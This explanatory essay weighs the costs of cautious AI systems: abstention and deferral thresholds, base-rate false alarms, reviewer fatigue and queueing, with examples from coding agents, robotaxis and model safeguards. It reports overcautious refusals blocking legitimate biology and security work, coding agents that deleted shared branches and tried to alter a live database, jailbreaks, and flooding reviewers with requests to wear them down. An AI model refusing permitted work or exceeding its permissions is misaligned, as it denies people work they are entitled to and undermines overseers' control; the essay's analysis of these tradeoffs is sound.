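# The costs of cautious AI: lost usefulness, overloaded human reviewers and pressure from competitors

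## How AI systems decline to act or ask a person first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer medical questions, write software and drive taxis, but they regularly encounter cases that they cannot judge well. An unsure system can act on its best guess, abstain or defer. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, with nobody else taking up the case. Deferring, which engineers also call escalating, means handing the decision to a person or waiting for a person's approval. Both prevent some harm, but they leave useful work undone, and somebody has to answer the deferred requests. Developers choose how often a system abstains or defers. This choice matters more now that many AI systems are agents, programs that edit files, run commands or send messages as they carry out long tasks largely by themselves.

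### A chatbot, a coding agent and a robotaxi

A chatbot abstains by replying "I don't know", but chatbots often fail to do this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They suggest including a confidence threshold in each question. For example, a question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one.

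A threshold is the level of estimated risk or doubt above which a system abstains or defers. A chatbot that must be 90% confident to answer has a threshold of 10% doubt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of introducing a threshold in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, it had to choose one of four options and got 63.7% right. The second time, it could also decline, and they told it that it was better to be safe than sorry. It got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and it declined the other 56.6%, although every question had a correct option. Its coverage, the share of cases that a system handles without abstaining or deferring, fell from 100% to 43.4%.

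On those 1,000 questions, the model made about 230 fewer mistakes and gave about 340 fewer right answers. Kumaran and colleagues worked out that it behaved as if it needed roughly 77% confidence to answer, though it sometimes answered below that level and sometimes declined above it.

Current models differ widely in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. It declined the rest or answered them in part. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but guesses far more often. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of all questions and 72.6% of those it did not get right. Neither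 model's rate of guessing is good or bad by itself, because a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but provides no answers, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

A coding agent works on a real computer, where a mistake can destroy something. So Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database.

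Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second AI model that judges the riskier actions. The agent can read files and edit inside the project without a check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way without interrupting the user. In effect, the system has abstained from that action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and defers to the user.

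Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, employs remote workers who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car may ask a worker to confirm which lane the cones close. The car stays in control while it waits and keeps using its own sensors, and the scene may clear up before the answer arrives. The car can also reject the worker's advice, whereas a Claude Code user who refuses a command stops it.

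AI systems decline to act or ask a person first only if somebody builds them to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a system with no mechanism for handing over can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless.

### Errors and costs

Any threshold produces both false alarms, which are harmless cases that the system blocks or sends to a person, and misses, which are harmful cases that the system or the reviewer lets through. Anthropic measured both for its two-step classifier. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a separate set of 52 real cases. When a slower step re-examined whatever the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because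 the set is small, but a drop in false alarms usually comes with a rise in misses.

Caution costs four things. The most obvious is work not done, like the 340 or so right answers that GPT-4o withheld.

Asking a person first can also cause delays. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some of them blocking intersections.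 Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

Cautious AI also takes up reviewers' time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The ratio of cars to workers is a poor guide to the strain on each worker, which depends on the deferral load, the number of requests a reviewer receives in a given time. One worker can comfortably serve 43 cars if they need help at different times, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars send requests at once.

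Requests for approval use up reviewers' attention, and this loss is the hardest to see. A request protects people only if the reviewer examines it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the harmful requests they receive that they stop, so someone who receives nine and stops six has a catch rate of two thirds. Alarm fatigue, a term familiar from hospital wards, means that people respond less to warnings after receiving many, most of them false. Anthropic writes of "approval fatigue" among Claude Code's users, who accept 93% of the requests they see and over time stop paying close attention.

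In the extreme case, reviewers rubber-stamp requests, approving them without examining them. Tiredness is only one cause. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records by computer and sent people debt notices. According to EDPS, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but heavy workloads and poor training made this harder, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

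A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, though. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer approves nearly all of them too.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous and the rest safe. A detector scores each action for risk, and any action scoring above a threshold goes to a human reviewer. The company running the agent can set a high threshold, which flags only actions that look clearly risky, or a low one, which flags anything slightly doubtful.

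| | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged (of 10) | 9 | 10 |
| Safe actions flagged (of 990) | 50 | 490 |
| Requests to the reviewer per day | 59 | 500 |
| Share of requests that are dangerous | 15% | 2% |
| Coverage | 94% | 50% |

At the narrow threshold, the detector flags 90% of dangerous actions and only 5% of safe ones. But 50 of its 59 alarms are false, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 85% of the flagged actions. At the broad threshold, the same reviewer would approve 98%.

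Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 1%, which means 99 safe actions for every dangerous one. A small error rate on a very large group yields more alarms than a high success rate on a tiny group. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags and *f* the share of safe actions that it flags, then

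share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the narrow threshold, *p* is 0.01, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is about 0.05, so 15% of the detector's alarms are real. With the same detector, about 95% of alarms would be real if half of all actions were dangerous, but fewer than 2% would be if only one action in 1,000 were. When reviewers complain about false alarms, the detector may be excellent and dangerous actions may simply be rare.

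A better detector helps. At the error rates Anthropic measured, the fast filter alone would raise about 93 alarms on these 1,000 actions, one in ten of them real. The full two-step classifier would raise about 12, two thirds of them real, but it would miss nearly 2 of the 10 dangerous actions. In ordinary office work, probably fewer than one action in a hundred is dangerous. If one in a thousand were dangerous, only about a sixth of the full classifier's alarms would be real.

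The broad threshold sends the reviewer a tenth dangerous action each day, along with 440 more false alarms. Over an eight-hour shift, the reviewer gets a request about every eight minutes with the narrow threshold and slightly more than one a minute with the broad one. Whether the broad threshold is worth using depends on how much damage the tenth action would do compared with the burden of an interruption, and on whether the reviewer's catch rate stays the same at 500 requests a day.

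People who build, study and regulate AI systems hold four broad views on caution. Some think it is worthwhile because a single serious harm can outweigh hundreds of needless interruptions. Others reply that too many requests for approval make a system less safe, because an overloaded reviewer approves dangerous actions along with harmless ones. A more pessimistic view is that competition removes caution whatever its merits, because customers move to the product that interrupts them least. Many engineers believe that a well-designed system can protect people as well with a few well-chosen requests as with hundreds.

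## The case for caution: rare, serious harms justify many false alarms

Supporters of frequent checks point out that a needless request takes up a couple of minutes of someone's time, whereas a deleted database can take weeks to rebuild. If one harm is thousands of times as bad as one interruption, they argue, a company can justify thousands of interruptions to prevent it.

### When a review is worth its cost

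Suppose an action is harmful with probability *p* and the harm would cost *L*. If the system acts without asking, the expected loss (the average over many such actions) is *pL*. If the system asks first, the company pays *c* for the review. The reviewer catches a share *r* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss becomes *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the threshold: the system should ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*rL*).

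Say a review costs $2, which buys two minutes from someone paid $60 an hour, and a harm costs $10,000. With a reviewer who catches everything, the threshold is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. For actions exactly at that threshold, the company pays for 5,000 reviews to stop one harm, and it breaks even although 4,999 of the alarms are false. The threshold moves in proportion to the size of the harm:

| Cost of the harm | Ask above this risk (reviewer catches all) | Ask above this risk (reviewer catches half) |
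|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| $1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 250 million |

If a reviewer catches half the share of harmful actions they did before, the minimum probability of harm that justifies asking them only doubles. The severity of the harm affects this threshold far more, because it can vary by a factor of millions.

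The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of an agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day. With a perfect reviewer, the broad threshold prevents one more harm a day than the narrow one but generates 441 more requests. At $2 each, those requests cost $882, so the broad threshold saves money if a harm costs more than that. If a harm costs $10,000, the company is about $9,100 a day better off with the broad threshold. If the typical harm is an afternoon of lost work worth $500, the narrow threshold is better.

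The threshold rule supports the broad threshold because the risk among the 441 extra requests is about 0.23%, more than ten times the 0.02% at which a $2 review is worth its cost to prevent a $10,000 harm. A reviewer using the broad threshold would approve 98% of the requests they saw and might well conclude that the system was badly tuned, but the rule doesn't depend on the overall approval rate.

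### Chow's reject option

The rule is nearly as old as machine classification. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow let a machine that read printed characters reject a character instead of guessing, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost, or with the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a later paper by Chow, related the number of errors to the number of rejections.

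Chow proposed rejecting a case whenever its most likely label is not likely enough. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Of ten characters at that threshold, the machine would misread one, so rejecting all ten avoids one error and gives up nine correct readings. The test question with a nine-point penalty has the same 90% threshold, because a wrong answer scores ten points less than a right one, and declining scores one point less.

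Chow's 1970 version of the rule treated all errors as equally bad. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that later researchers extended it to errors of any severity, so that a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. When a chatbot refuses, the loss from abstaining is the value of the answer it withholds. GPT-4o gave up about 340 right answers to avoid 230 mistakes, which was worthwhile if a mistake does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is doubtful for a trivia quiz but obviously true for a drug dose.

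Weighing the harm from errors against the burden of rejections can be hard, especially when they are measured in different units, such as patients harmed and hours of work. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. A developer can fix the highest acceptable rate of harm among the cases the system handles and then maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise harm. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which ranks cases by risk and rejects the riskiest. So a hospital that refuses to put a dollar value on a patient's life can still choose a threshold, though that threshold implies a relative weight for harm and work.

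*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces research on "learning to defer" back to Chow's 1957 paper. That research extends Chow's machine, which only abstained, by adding a person who takes over. In the basic form, the system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the system to get it right.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions should have a lower threshold for review, partly because mistakes cost more. If an agent moves the wrong file to a recycle bin, the user spends perhaps $20 worth of time getting it back, so a $2 review is worthwhile only if the risk of a mistake is above 10%. If the agent erases the only copy of a file worth $10,000, the threshold is 0.02%. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), gives the example of an assistant that is told to clean up a desktop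 and deletes the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on guesses about the user's wishes, and to ask when necessary.

Economists also argue for caution because waiting has value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat when its damage is uncertain and permanent. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until more information arrives. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, it can keep the forest for a total yield of 320, compared with 140 from clearing it late. If the forest proves ordinary, the government can still clear it late for 140, compared with 60 from keeping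 it.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that promised now to keep the forest forever would get 190 on average. One that waited and then chose would get 230, because it would keep the forest if it proved valuable and clear it if it proved ordinary. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if it yields more than 230, whereas a simple comparison of clearing with keeping would put the threshold at 190.

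An agent that asks before deleting a folder is in a similar position. It can still delete the folder after the user replies, but it can't bring the folder back. But the OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved, so it doesn't help to ask a user who has no idea what the folder contains. Delay can also do permanent damage, as when the world keeps warming while governments wait for better climate science. And the extra value of waiting may be modest. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that this value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. For AI systems too, the size of the harm is probably the main reason for caution.

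### Doubtful estimates and look-alike requests

The threshold rule needs a value for *p*, and the system's own estimate may be wrong. Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that knowing them is impossible in practice.

When thresholds are very low, this doubt favours caution. Suppose a system puts the risk of an action at 0.01%, half the 0.02% threshold, and goes ahead. Suppose also that estimates like this are right nine times in ten, but in the tenth case the system has misunderstood the situation and the real risk is 1%. The average risk is then about 0.11%, more than five times the threshold, so the system should have asked. Overestimates can't balance this out, because the real risk can't be more than 0.01 percentage points below an estimate of 0.01%.

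Testing can't easily show that harm is rare. To be 95% confident that harm occurs less than once in 5,000 actions, a developer would need to watch about 15,000 similar actions without seeing any harm, and nobody has such a record for a new kind of task.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates "novelty", where the system has seen little or nothing similar, from "ambiguity", where similar-looking cases have different correct answers. More data would help with novelty, but many biology requests are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic parts of snake venom. A person planning an attack can ask about the same kind of work and describe it as ordinary research.

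Computer security has the same problem. Professional testers break into systems with their owners' permission, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic writes that the two differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization. If a tester and a criminal send identical words, no classifier that sees only those words can tell them apart. The best estimate of *p* is then the share of people sending that request who mean harm, and any rule that refuses the criminals also refuses the testers.

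Even so, a refusal prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic therefore aims to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, while in principle allowing it to find easier ones.

### Safety margins

Some developers go further and block requests that they believe are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier".

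One reason to accept false alarms is that classifiers make mistakes. A classifier with its boundary exactly at the edge of the harmful requests will miss some that are close to that edge, and moving the boundary outward catches more of them.

The other reason is that attackers look for mistakes. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and according to Anthropic, many jailbreaks are narrow, opening up only one specific behaviour. With a margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may obtain only help that was almost certainly harmless anyway. A margin offers much less protection against a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

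Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, and at launch it blocked almost all biology questions. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, the company conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It chose them because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, which makes *L* very large. For the same reason, Anthropic chose a wider margin for the successor model, Fable 5.1, because it had become better at cyberattacks.

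OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). Flagged users have a higher *p*, so the threshold rule supports treating them more strictly, while everyone else keeps more of the model's usefulness. But flags can be wrong, and OpenAI warns that its cyber safeguards may occasionally catch legitimate defensive work.

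### Objections and replies

A large enough *L* pushes the threshold almost to zero. If an action could do a billion dollars of damage, a $2 review is worth its cost even if the risk is only one in 500 million. No detector can distinguish that from no risk, so the system would have to ask about almost everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar complaint about precaution in government in *Paralyzing Principle*. Every option carries risks, he argues, so a regulator who tries to guard against all of them must forbid every option, including doing nothing.

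Defenders of caution can answer that Sunstein also accepts spending heavily to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. In the later *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues for special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underestimate the expected loss from catastrophes. Defenders can add that *L* differs from one action to the next. Reading a file in a test project can't cause a billion dollars of damage, and Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read such files unchecked.

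This reply works well for most of what a coding agent does, because engineers can usually put a limit on the worst outcome. It works less well for a question about viruses, where the worst outcome is an epidemic and the probability is a guess. Changing that guess from one in a million to one in a billion can reverse the conclusion, and no available evidence would settle which is right. In such cases, a developer applying the rule has to state its assumptions, but it still has to decide how much risk to accept.

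The rule also treats *r* as a constant. In the 1,000-action example, the reviewer was as careful with 500 requests as with 59. Mou and colleagues note that most research on deferral makes the same assumption. Real reviewers tire, however. Automatic refusal avoids this problem, but the refused work doesn't get done.

Refusing can also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who protect computer systems have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for help with a software flaw is an attacker who would use the answer to do $100,000 of damage. The expected harm is then $100 per answer. Refusing is right if it wastes only $20 of the average person's time, but it does more harm than answering if it leaves flaws unrepaired that cost the average person $150.

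Developers defend broad filters in several ways. Instead of refusing a flagged request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, so the user still gets some help. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, and it later narrowed the filter. The delay is a fair reason for not waiting, but it doesn't show that the first filter had to be so broad.

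Vetted access is the strongest reply, because it lowers *p*. If only one in 100,000 approved users is an attacker, the expected harm of an answer in the example falls from $100 to $1, so answering is better even if a refusal would waste only $20. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security professionals works on this principle. According to Axios, one tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and another offers a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced research on software flaws.

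Vetting helps only people who pass it, and only once a vetting programme exists. In August 2026, Anthropic was still sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

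## The case against asking too often: overloaded reviewers stop checking

Critics of frequent checks argue that each request lowers the attention a reviewer gives to the next, so past some point asking more often lets more harm through. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, on people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions. Brandwine says they start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and soon a poor one.

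The example agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. The narrow threshold sends the reviewer 59 requests, including 9 of the dangerous actions. A reviewer who catches 90% of those 9 stops 8.1 a day on average. The broad threshold sends 500 requests, including all 10 dangerous actions, so it does better only if the reviewer still catches more than 81% of them. If the catch rate drops to 60%, the reviewer stops 6, and the company has paid for 441 extra reviews a day while suffering about two more harms.

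### What each request takes from the others

The threshold rule told the system to ask when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*. The cost *c* covers the reviewer's two minutes and leaves out any effect on other requests. Suppose one more request lowers the catch rate for all the others by a small amount *a*, and *H* of those others are harmful. Asking then lets through *a* × *H* extra harms on average, so it is worthwhile only when

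*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *a* × *H* × *L*.

Dividing by *rL* gives the new threshold: the system should ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*rL*) + *aH*/*r*.

The attention term, *aH*/*r*, doesn't contain *L*. If harms are ten times as bad, catching this one is worth ten times as much, but the other harms that a distracted reviewer now misses are also ten times as bad. The threshold therefore no longer falls to zero as *L* grows.

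If the catch rate falls steadily from 90% at 59 requests to 60% at 500, each extra request lowers it by about 0.07 percentage points. With 9 harmful requests already in the pile, the attention term is about 0.7%, more than thirty times the 0.02% that the old rule gave for a $10,000 harm. The 441 extra requests at the broad threshold carry an average risk of 0.23%, which easily justified a $2 review under the old rule but is too low to justify one under the new rule.

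The calculation assumes that the harms are about equally bad. If an agent is about to wipe a company's only backup, it should still ask, even if the question makes the reviewer slightly worse at spotting botched file edits. Reviewers' limited attention is a reason not to ask about everything, but it is a much weaker reason to skip questions about the most harmful actions.

### Why reviewers miss more

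Psychologists have found several reasons why people miss dangers, and not all of them depend on the number of requests.

Distrust after false alarms is the best-known reason people stop checking. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), people gradually become less likely to act in advance on warnings about hazards with many false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and set off alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all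 of them or none.

Suppose reviewers treated an agent's requests that way, reading a random share equal to the share that are dangerous and approving the rest unread. At the narrow threshold, they would read 15% of the requests and catch, on average, 1.4 of the 9 dangerous ones. At the broad threshold, they would read 2% and catch 0.2 of the 10. Real reviewers should do better, because a request to delete a database looks different from a request to rename a file, while the students had only lights and sounds to judge by.

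Distrust may not be inevitable either. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* asked people about dangerous weather and found no evidence that false alarms made them take the danger less seriously. But people hear storm warnings only a few times a year, so the finding may not apply to reviewers who get 500 requests a day.

Reviewers also miss some things just because those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that it has been hard to reduce. The Association for Psychological Science's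 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity depends on the share of requests that are dangerous, not on how many requests a reviewer handles. Dangerous actions make up 15% of requests at the narrow threshold and 2% at the broad one, so lowering the threshold could make each dangerous action harder to catch, even for a reviewer with plenty of time. It is uncertain how far this applies to reading commands rather than searching pictures.

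Researchers also disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people can tell targets from other objects about as well when targets are rare, but become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker than the average. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were asked at intervals whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty answers, which people often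 correct if they get the chance. A user who has approved a command seldom gets that chance, because the command has already run.

Attention also fades with time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for occasional signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and kept falling for the rest of the two-hour watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, notes that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to be attentive did nothing. Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch see less, become reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking. Mackworth's volunteers had to notice each signal unprompted, whereas an agent requesting approval interrupts its user. The research is therefore a better argument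 against making someone watch an agent's activity log all day than against frequent approval requests.

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite mistakes. People rely too heavily on a machine and stop monitoring it, or they neglect it, commonly because its alarms have often been false. Someone who reviews an agent's requests can easily make both mistakes at once. After 490 harmless requests, the reviewer trusts the agent more and its alarms less, and either is a reason to click "approve". Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger was.

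*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where operators take over only when the automatic controls fail. Their skills decay because they no longer run the plant by hand, yet they step in when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Programmers who approve code all day instead of writing it may lose their judgement in the same way. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving code takes even less thought than keeping a log when the reviewer only has to click a button.

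But Bainbridge pointed out that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice, and that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in. A reviewer who gets two requests a month could check them as badly, for lack of practice, as a tired reviewer who gets 500 a day.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

At two minutes a request, even a tireless reviewer can answer only 240 requests in an eight-hour day. The narrow threshold's 59 requests take about a quarter of that day. The broad threshold produces 500, which adds 260 to the backlog every day.

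Waits grow long well before that point, because requests bunch together. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length as standard queueing models assume, then for a single reviewer

average wait = average review time × *u*/(1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the day that the reviewer spends reviewing. A reviewer who is busy a quarter of the time keeps people waiting about 40 seconds. At 80% the wait is 8 minutes, and at 95% it is 38 minutes.

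When requests arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, applies Little's law to human review, so the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. After five days at the broad threshold, the backlog is 1,300 requests, and a new request waits more than five working days.

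*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a group of agents can produce so much work that reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the checks. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request would have to cut that to 58 seconds to clear 500 in a day, but the records would still show that a person approved every action. The author presents the benefit of more selective review as a design claim and did not measure review depth or the defects that reviewers miss.

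Hurried reviews also create work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI output, where every missed error comes back later as a task. In that model, AI can cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. It can relieve an overloaded team only if checking the output and fixing missed errors together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

Research on deferral typically assigns a fixed penalty to each question put to an expert. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that a team has a fixed number of hours, so every case added to the queue delays all the later ones. They call the penalty for that delay the "shadow price of capacity", and they prove that in their model the best threshold for sending a case to a person rises with the backlog. A busy team should therefore let the system decide more cases alone and accept some extra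 errors in return for faster answers. When the system becomes less reliable, for instance because the incoming cases have changed, the best threshold falls and more cases go to people. Wang and Rachev also identify a combined limit of workload and unreliability beyond which no threshold can keep the system safe without an endlessly growing queue.

A system can also stop waiting for a reviewer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, requires designers to state how long each kind of action stays reversible and to limit the wait accordingly. If a request exceeds its limit, the system denies the action, and the work goes undone even though a person was nominally in charge of it. Stopping is not always safe either. Waymo's cars blocked intersections when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut.

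### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, combines a risk detector with a reviewer who gets worse as requests pile up. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most are deliberately hard cases, such as disguised commands to delete files, or commands that look alarming and do no harm. Fixed rules give the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, scores the rest. Actions that score below the threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer. Turan assigned these costs:

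| Correct label | Cost if the action runs unasked | Cost if it goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Counting only these losses, escalating almost everything loses the fewest points. Sending all 125 actions to the reviewer loses 73 points, compared with 1,810 for letting them all run.

Turan then gives the reviewer a limited capacity, *C*. The reviewer's reliability at request number *n* is

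*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request until the 65th, and from then on the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. For each capacity, Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting as dangerous any action that needed approval or blocking.

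| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best escalation rate. If the system escalates everything, about 47 do.

Even so, the best policy sends this reviewer 80 requests, more than three times the capacity, because an exhausted reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangers, while those that run without a request are never caught. The number is also high because two thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous. When dangers are rare, the same fatigue curve is a much stronger reason to ask less often. In the 1,000-action example, with the dangers spread evenly through the day, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would stop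 7.2 of them at the narrow threshold and 2.7 at the broad one. The broad threshold would stop more only if the reviewer could handle more than about 420 requests a day before starting to tire.

Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed their fatigue curve, without fitting its slope, floor or capacity to real people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which is too generous, and never recovers during the session, which is probably too harsh. Turan also chose the labels, which reasonable people could dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The model makes the argument precise, but finding the actual turning point would require measurements of real reviewers.

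A high volume of requests is also a security problem, because anyone who can generate harmless requests can wear down the reviewer who has to spot a harmful one.

### When more requests still help

If reviewers have time to spare, an extra request may take almost no attention away from the others. Going from 20 requests a day to 40 probably changes little, and in that case the simple threshold rule still holds.

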